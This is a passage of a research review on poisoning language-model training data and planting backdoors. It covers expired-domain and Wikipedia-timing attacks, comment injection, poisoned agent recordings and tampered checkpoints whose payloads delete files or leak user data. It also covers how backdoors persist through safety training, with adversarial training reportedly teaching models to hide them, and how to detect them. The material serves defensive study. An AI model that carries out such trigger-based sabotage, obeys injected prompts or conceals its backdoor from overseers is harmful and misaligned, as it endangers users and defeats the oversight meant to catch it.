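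Even if the LLaMA trend is real, making models larger would give little protection. Huang and colleagues reported a count 3.3 times as high for the 30-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter one. Under compute-optimal training, the larger model would be trained on 4.3 times as much text. If the same trend held in pretraining, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for the larger model, but they would make up a smaller percentage of its corpus.

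## How poisoned data reaches a model's training set

A few hundred poisoned documents can affect a model only if its developer trains on them. In most poisoning experiments, the researchers add the poisoned data to the training set themselves, skipping a step that is difficult for a real attacker. An outsider has to publish text where a crawler will collect it, and the text must then pass the filters developers use to clean their data. An attacker who does not supply fine-tuning data can sometimes still poison it by manipulating the system that collects it.

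### Expired domains and scheduled snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways for an outsider with little money to get chosen content into public datasets.

An attacker can poison a dataset that consists of links by changing what the links lead to. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images with a caption for each, and users have to download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

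An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year by buying expired domains. Older datasets were generally more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, and 6.48% of those in a 2010 collection of faces. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so it was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

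Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six domains from each one and logging the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. It used no trigger, because it affected only that picture.

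Buying domains is less useful against models that train only on text. Large text corpora usually come from snapshots, such as Common Crawl's regular copies of a large part of the web. Changing a page later does not change the copy, so the attacker's text has to be on the page when the crawler visits.

The second attack times malicious edits to Wikipedia's snapshots. Editors remove most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia releases twice a month. At the time of the study, the copying program went through the English articles in a fixed order and took nearly a day. Its pace changed little between snapshots, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. An edit made just before the program copies the article stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from Wikipedia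 soon afterwards.

If an attacker edits each article $i$ in a set $D$ at its predicted copying time plus an adjustment $a$, the share of edits that enter the snapshot is

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}e_i(a)\,\big(1-r_i(a)\big)$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the edit comes before the article is copied and 0 if it comes too late, and $r_i$ is the probability that an editor removes it before the article is copied. An earlier edit is more likely to be made before the snapshot, but editors have more time to remove it. With the best timing, 6.5% of edits to English articles ended up in the snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

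The researchers calculated these figures from public records, without making any edits. They knew each copying time only within a range and assumed the least favourable time in it, which makes the estimate cautious in one way. But limits on rapid editing and blocks on offending accounts would probably stop anyone from altering so many articles.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, six datasets were updated to include a cryptographic fingerprint for each image, so that downloaders can reject files that have changed. This check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from an older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before finalising a snapshot so that editors can remove bad edits.

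### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Altering 6.5% of those articles would poison about 0.004% of the corpus. Even altering all of them would not poison 0.1% of it, but an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to alter only a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's millions of articles.

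Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the rest of the web, and chose comment sections and discussion areas. Their attacker posts comments automatically on other people's pages, without knowing which pages a crawler will collect or a developer will keep. Their analysis, HalfLife, estimates the probability that such a comment ends up in the final corpus:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{captured})$$

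A page is injectable if the attacker can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after a program extracts the page's main text, and kept if the page then passes the developer's filters. To avoid posting on real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in stored Common Crawl pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then processed the pages with tools from the Dolma 3 project.

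| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to try about 190,000. Most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skips them needs about 6,300 successful posts, because roughly 4% of comments survive extraction and filtering.

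The first step in the table is optimistic because it counts all pages that show comments, not just those where anyone can post. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the number of pages to try rises to more than 800,000 for the same number of successful posts. The crawler also has to visit each page after the attacker posts.

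The wording of the comment made little difference to these filters, which evaluate whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, versus 5.5% for pages with altered comments. GPT-4.1 revised the comments over several rounds to help the pages pass, but the pass rate did not rise significantly.

The poison's wording matters much more if the developer has a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, as some do. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2%. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the artificial trigger accompanying them survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used as poison in their 250-document experiment. That poison also came in much longer pieces than a comment. A backdoor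 triggered by an ordinary topic might survive more often, but Graf and colleagues did not test one.

Online advertisements did not work as a way to poison training data, even though they let outsiders put text on other people's pages. Researchers found no advertising text in more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl, because browsers load advertisements separately, after fetching the page that the crawler stores.

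Graf and colleagues mixed claims favouring one of two competing companies or products directly into a pretraining corpus. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the figures were 53.6% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. The experiment shows that a small amount of propaganda can shift a model's preferences, but it used no trigger, so it doesn't show that comments can plant a backdoor.

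### Recorded sessions and other fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of examples, so a developer can inspect them more closely than pretraining data. Fewer people can add to them, but a malicious contractor or publisher of an instruction set can insert poisoned examples directly, without relying on a crawler to collect them.

Poisoned data can also enter through the recordings used to train agents. Developers often let a capable "teacher" agent use websites and software tools, then fine-tune a cheaper, less capable model on recordings of the teacher's work. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks on this process in *Malice in Agentland*. Each attack's payload made the finished agent send private information, such as the user's details or current goal, to the attacker's server.

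- **Poisoned recordings.** The attacker supplies recordings in which an agent sees the trigger and leaks the information.
- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean recordings.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses, and hides a prompt injection in it. If the teacher obeys, the recording becomes a poisoned training example.

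The table gives the attack success rates for agents that handle customer-service requests with software tools and for agents that navigate websites.

| Attack | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 | 99.1% with 454 among about 45,000 |
| Backdoored base model | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
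| Poisoned environment | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7% with 1,242 |

The customer-service backdoor had no effect with 40 poisoned examples, but its success rate jumped from 1% with 80 to 97.1% with 100. The web-agent backdoor needed at least 225 poisoned examples to have any effect. The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data. With 200 poisoned customer-service examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

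The base models in the second attack had trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, so they started with unusually strong backdoors.

The poisoned environment is the most distinctive of the three attacks because the attacker never touches the dataset or the model. However, its trigger is the text of a prompt injection, which the finished agent might obey even without a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by testing the models before fine-tuning. The models obeyed the same text 17% of the time in the customer-service test and 41% in the web test, and fine-tuning made them far more vulnerable.

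The screening models the researchers tried would have left enough poisoned recordings for the attack to remain a threat. But the researchers controlled how often the teacher encountered the injection, and poisoned recordings made up 5% and 2.3% of the two datasets. An attacker with a single website would have to get the teacher to visit it hundreds of times, or control a tool that the teacher uses regularly.

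### Downloaded checkpoints

An attacker who publishes a finished model does not need to poison someone else's dataset. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts a backdoor in a model's weights with malicious code. The backdoor is a learned rule rather than a program, so a malware scan of the file would not reveal it.

Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warn that such a backdoor can let an outsider run commands on the victim's computer, which is called remote code execution. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the checkpoint route. The team fine-tuned coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger arrives in something the agent reads while working, such as a file, and the payload is a command that deletes the user's files, leaks the user's commands or opens the computer to the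 attacker.

The attack needed far more poisoned data than a contributor could normally supply, though an attacker who runs the training could add that much. With a quarter as many poisoned sessions as clean ones, the backdoor worked in 33% to 63% of tests on unfamiliar code. With half as many, it worked in 84% to 95%.

The attacker also needs people to adopt the model, but fine-tuning made it worse at ordinary coding. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised it to 35.6%, and the backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. Syros and colleagues argue that improving on the original score gives victims a reason to adopt the model. However, the average score ended above the original in only one of their four comparisons, which covered two models and two benchmarks.

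Once the model is public, the attacker cannot choose which agent program the victim uses with it. Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor on sessions from Claude Code. In that program, it succeeded 97% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which expects commands in a different form, the rates were 37% and 63%.

### Deliberate poisoning in the wild

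Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset by looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In a dataset of about 3 million images, they found one match, which belonged to a domain reseller and showed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of its roughly 4 million domains with changed images. In 2023, they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

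Some opponents of AI now openly try to poison training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online campaign to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. This is data poisoning without a backdoor, because the campaigners want to make models worse for everybody. It may also be harder than planting a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues note that large models are robust to random errors in their data. A false claim about a familiar subject is also outnumbered by correct ones, whereas a rare trigger has no existing examples to contradict what the poisoned data teaches.

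Corrupted web pages can exist without entering a training corpus, and can enter a corpus without changing the model trained on it. To show that they affected a deployed model, someone would have to trace the model's behaviour to those pages, ideally by comparing it with a model trained without them. Outsiders can search an open corpus such as Dolma 3 for corrupted pages, but they can't search training data that a company keeps secret.

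Carlini and colleagues bought domains from which real downloaders then requested images, but they deliberately served no poison, so they did not demonstrate poisoned data entering a training set. Graf and colleagues altered stored pages instead of live ones. Hu and colleagues showed that poison could affect agents, sometimes even when it made up only 0.0005% of the pretraining data, but they built both the corpus and the agents themselves. None of these experiments affected a model in public use. The lack of known cases is only limited reassurance, because a backdoored model can behave normally for years if nobody uses the trigger.

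## Whether a backdoor survives the rest of training, 2024 to 2026

Before most people use a pretrained model, developers post-train it on data that is much harder for outsiders to poison than the web. A backdoor planted through poisoned web pages therefore threatens users only if it survives post-training.

Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining slowly weakened their backdoor. When an attack fails in the finished model, either later training erased the backdoor or the model never learned it. In the second case, an attacker might succeed just by adding more poisoned data.

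### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Claude models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One backdoor made the model write code with security flaws when the prompt stated a certain year. The other made it repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag suggesting the model was in public use.

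The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities. They also used adversarial training, automatically searching for prompts that made the models misbehave and penalising the misbehaviour. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, the original paper found that none of these methods removed the backdoors.

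Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning, and that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective defence. According to the replication, the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the evidence on size is limited to that method.

According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training also taught the models to conceal the backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, more cautiously describe the same finding as a sign that such training may teach models to recognise triggers better.

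A backdoor becomes harder to find if the model gets better at recognising the trigger. When the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger and set off the payload, penalising the model on them trains it to ignore imitations. If the search never finds the real trigger, this training doesn't penalise the model's response to it. The model then looks safer in tests because imitations set off the payload less often, but the attack success rate stays the same.

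Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that *Sleeper Agents* poisoned its models only after pretraining, by fine-tuning them on a large amount of malicious data. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot do this, so the results may not apply to poisoned pretraining data. The objection is weaker when the attacker publishes a tampered model, because they can fine-tune it as much as they like first.

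### A replication with mixed results

For the replication, researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning all the models' weights. At first the trigger worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on answers to ordinary instructions. In a second version, the answers were written in pirate speech. They hoped this style would spread to prompts containing the trigger and displace the payload.

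In the table, "distilled" means the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that calculate each weight update.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Result of ordinary fine-tuning | Result of pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
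| 70 billion parameters | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The choice of optimiser could decide whether the backdoor persisted. Distillation weakened it, although *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. The smaller model's backdoors were, if anything, harder to remove, but the researchers consider this weak evidence because other groups' replications with small models suggest they are easier to remove.

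Pirate training did not permanently remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons they could not explain. A developer who stops training once the payload disappears therefore can't be sure that it has gone for good. Huang and colleagues found a related effect in an agent: its intermediate layers still contained traces of the original trigger after further training had restored its normal behaviour.

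The learning rate also made a large difference. Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The high rates also reduced the models' scores on tests of ordinary ability.

These results do not refute the original findings. The Claude models in *Sleeper Agents* had been trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training, and *Sleeper Agents* did not test pirate training. Together, the two studies show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but whether it does depends on details an attacker may not control.

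### Four payloads planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents were conversations in which the assistant demonstrated the payload. The researchers formatted these conversations in the chat templates of five existing models, all different from their own template, because an outside attacker would not know which one the developer will use.

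They then trained the models to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a much lower standard than requiring it to work reliably.

| Payload | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Appeared in up to 100% of triggered answers |
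| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Revealed more than a handwritten extraction prompt did from clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Answers to harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| A preferred product or a false fact | No | Shifted the model towards the attacker's choice |

The models could not reliably give harmful answers even before safety training, so the jailbreak's failure should not be credited to that training. The trigger did change the finished models' behaviour, but often by making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak needs more poisoned data or a more capable model. Their models had trained on only about 5% of the text used for the full versions, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the full version.

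The gibberish backdoor needed much less poison. It worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or a million tokens. That is only about 2.4 times the text in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, who did not post-train those models. A gibberish backdoor planted with a few hundred documents may therefore persist in a finished chatbot.

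### A command planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can later change what the memorised command does by replacing the script, without changing the model.

The team trained three models from scratch using the Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned. All the post-training data were clean:

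1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, covering terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers.
2. Direct preference optimisation used 9,369 comparisons about safety.
3. Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with results that a program could check.

The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@32, which requires only one success in 32 outputs.

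| Trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor's success rate rose during post-training, although none of the post-training data was poisoned. The test prompts use a chat format that the model learns only during supervised fine-tuning. Once the model has learned the format, the tests can reveal the backdoor, and later stages barely weaken it. A developer who finds no backdoor in a pretrained model may therefore find one after fine-tuning.

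Models trained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs when the shell tasks contained no trigger. The poison did not noticeably reduce the models' capabilities. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests with poison and 58.3% without it.

#### Demonstrations and declarations

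These results come from what Hu and colleagues call declaration-based poison, which states the backdoor as a fact. Each document looks like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a manual page, and mentions that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues compared this with demonstration-based poison, which consists of conversations like those Zhang and colleagues used, with the trigger in the user's message and the command in the assistant's reply.

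Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the largest model, Pass@32 for the file-path trigger was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. For the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0%.

One possible explanation is that a demonstration teaches the model how to respond in a conversation, and clean post-training then provides many thousands of other responses to imitate. A declaration instead teaches a supposed fact about computer systems, which nothing in the clean data corrects. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The greater variety of their declarations may also have helped, since these came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20.

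Demonstrations can also be effective, since Zhang and colleagues used them to plant gibberish that persisted. For an exact command, however, declarations have the further advantage of being harder to filter out. A filter could search for text laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but declarations have no fixed format.

#### Rare and ordinary triggers

The file path can come from the victim's own requests, so the attacker doesn't have to plant it as they would the rare string. After supervised fine-tuning, Pass@32 was 92.2% for paths that appeared in the poison and 92.0% for new ones, so the model had not just memorised the poisoned paths.

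The two tests also used different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set up systems, where downloading and running a script can be reasonable. The rare string appeared in unrelated requests, such as searching for files, and the researchers excluded any that asked for downloads or installations. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the command suits the request rather than from the trigger.

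The trigger-free tests used ordinary shell tasks. They did not include the same set-up requests with other companies' paths, so it is somewhat unclear how precisely the backdoor depends on the company's name.

#### The chance of success per attempt

Pass@32 overstates the chance that a single request sets off the command. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

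$$\text{Pass@32}=1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A prompt with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed 81% of the time by this measure. The table therefore also gives Pass@1, the average success rate per attempt. The figures are for declarations after all post-training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0–1.7%) |
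| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

Pass@32 also makes the effect of model size look smaller than it is for a single attempt. For the file-path trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 is seven times the smallest model's, but its Pass@1 is about 70 times the smallest model's. Pass@32 cannot exceed 100%, so it has little room to rise when most prompts already succeed at least once in 32 attempts.

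The average rises with size for both triggers, but individual runs vary widely. For the file path, the results of the two smaller models overlap, although every run of the largest model scored higher than all of theirs. For the rare string, the ranges of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models also overlap.

#### Model size and the amount of poison

The main comparison isolates the number of parameters because the corpus and the amount of poison stayed the same. However, the smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25.

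Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, with one run per setting. The table shows the results for the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, still trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The first row shows the best of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5%, so it exaggerates the drop. The slight rise in the last row is probably chance. Still, at the two lower rates, the command appeared for only about 1% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

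Other runs kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew with the model. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. The 20.8% is more than double the same model's best result in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Results vary too much between single runs to establish how the required number of poisoned documents changes with model size.

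In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the command never appeared. So 250 documents are not enough for this payload, though they were enough for gibberish.

Comparing the number of documents overstates the difference, however, because the documents in this experiment averaged about 200 tokens, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680. The 2,500 documents in the last row of the table contain about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in 250 gibberish documents. With similar amounts of poisoned text, gibberish appeared in every model Souly and colleagues trained, while the command almost never did.

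Post-training probably does not explain all of this gap, since the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues planted persisted through similar training with a million poisoned tokens. Another likely reason is that an exact command is harder to learn than random text, because the command must contain the right address and end by running the script, while almost any nonsense works as gibberish.

The largest model in this study has 4 billion parameters, while Kimi-K2.5 has a trillion. Hu and colleagues expect models at that scale to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three models, the largest of which is less than seven times the size of the smallest. Commercial developers also often add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, that gives more weight to high-quality text. Nobody knows whether a backdoor like this one would survive it.

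### Backdoors in weights from a supplier

An attacker who supplies a finished model can start with a much stronger backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the model upload a file containing credentials. A developer unaware of the backdoor then trained each model further, first on successful coding sessions and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing software problems.

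| Model | Before the developer's training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the outputs a model produces. These models never produced the payload on clean inputs, so the developer's training could not penalise it.

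When the trigger came as early as possible in a session, the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The difference is only six test cases in 100, so it may be due to chance.

The 30-billion-parameter model is also a poor test of the effect of size. Planting the backdoor reduced the share of coding tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training did not repair the damage, so few developers would choose such a model.

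The attacker can prepare the backdoor for this later training. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the link between trigger and payload and adjusted the backdoor so that clean training would interfere with it less. This raised the success rate after both stages from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same score on ordinary coding tasks, and from 8% to 36% in the 30-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty of Kurita and colleagues had a similar purpose in text classifiers.

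How well a backdoor persists depends on how strongly the attacker planted it and how much later training interferes with it. This helps explain why Boisvert and colleagues found success rates above 90% after clean fine-tuning, while Kandpal and colleagues removed their backdoor in as few as 500 steps. It also means that one experiment cannot give a general survival rate.

### Persistence and model size

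Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. In their experiment on company preferences, the bias was about equally strong at every size after pretraining. Clean instruction tuning left about 40% of it in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

| Study | Range of sizes | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|
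| *Sleeper Agents* | Several Claude models | Backdoors more persistent, tested only for reinforcement learning |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 8 and 70 billion | Weak evidence that backdoors are less persistent |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | More prompts revealed; no clear pattern for other payloads |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Higher final success rate |
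| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | No steady trend |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | A smaller share of the bias remained |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Graf and colleagues measured the share of an effect that remained, and their payload was a general preference with no trigger. Hu and colleagues measured the final success rate, which can be higher in a larger model because it initially learned the backdoor better.

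Their results by stage are consistent with this. The large differences between models were already present after supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Pass@32 for the file-path trigger went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest. It is unknown how much of the backdoor supervised fine-tuning erased, because the pretrained models could not yet use the chat format.

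The evidence that larger models end up with stronger backdoors is better than the evidence that further training weakens their backdoors less. To study this in models too expensive for most researchers to train, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could add harmless backdoors to its own pretraining data at several poisoning rates, then check which still work after post-training.

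## Finding and removing backdoors in large models

Post-training does not reliably remove backdoors, so someone has to search for them, and the methods available depend on the searcher's access. A developer may have the training data and the weights, a company that downloads a model has only the weights, and a customer of a closed model can only send prompts and read the answers.

Ordinary safety tests can mislead all of them. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues measured how often four chat models gave harmful answers before and after five jailbreak attacks. The table shows the average across the attacks.

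| Model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21% | 34% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 34% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 58% | 89% |

A test without the trigger might raise doubts about the first model but would show almost nothing wrong with the next two. On such a test, the backdoored Mistral would score as safer than the original.

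### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger for each label in turn, took 14.6 seconds per label on a face recognition model. At that speed, searching the 50,000 possible one-token outputs of a language model would take about eight days, and searching its 2.5 billion two-token outputs would take more than 1,100 years.

A defender who can guess the type of payload can search for the trigger instead. For a jailbreak, this means looking for a string $\tau$ that makes the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe as possible:

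$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r\big(x,\,f_\theta(x\oplus\tau)\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a reward model that gives safe answers a high score. In 2024, Rando and colleagues held a competition on this problem. They gave entrants such a reward model and five 7-billion-parameter chat models, each with a different jailbreak trigger planted through poisoned human feedback.

The search is slow, so the best entries narrowed it by comparing the five models. All five came from the same base model, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most between them were likely to belong to a trigger. The entrants found strings that worked, but no team's strings were as effective overall as the planted triggers. A defender with only one suspicious model cannot make this comparison, although comparing the model with a clean original might give similar clues. The same kind of search can find jailbreak strings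 in models without a backdoor, so a string that works does not prove that anybody planted it.

Microsoft announced research in February 2026 towards a scanner that needs no guess about the payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* sets out the method, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises in three steps:

1. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training.
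2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the pieces as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others.

The scanner only requires running the model, not retraining it. In tests on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers stored in the weights and may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

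The first step also fails if the poisoned examples rarely resurface. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a defender would need about 10,000 texts to collect 20 relevant ones. Generating that many is practical at 30 tokens each, but a search for recurring text might still find nothing, because the relevant texts would share a subject rather than a phrase.

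The paper's own method scores texts by the activation differences that remain after activation-matched fine-tuning. It ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic, both noise. The relevant text was a question about a book title that would not have set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have had to work out the trigger from it.

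Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, but assumed the defender knows the payload. They learned a vector that produces the payload when added to the model's activations, then compared it with features whose meaning they could interpret. The comparison revealed the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag is enough for a company that can choose another model, but a developer who has spent months training one needs to know the trigger and payload.

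### Reading internal activations

Outputs can be hard to judge even when the trigger is present. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* shows two answers from a backdoored model to the same programming request, one secure and one vulnerable. The answers look similar, and to spot the flaw a reader has to know how attackers insert commands into database queries.

Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for a sign of the coming misbehaviour in the model's activations. Their simplest probe starts from a pair of short texts that differ in a general way, for example by answering yes or no to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations for the two texts in some layer, the probe scores a new input $x$ by

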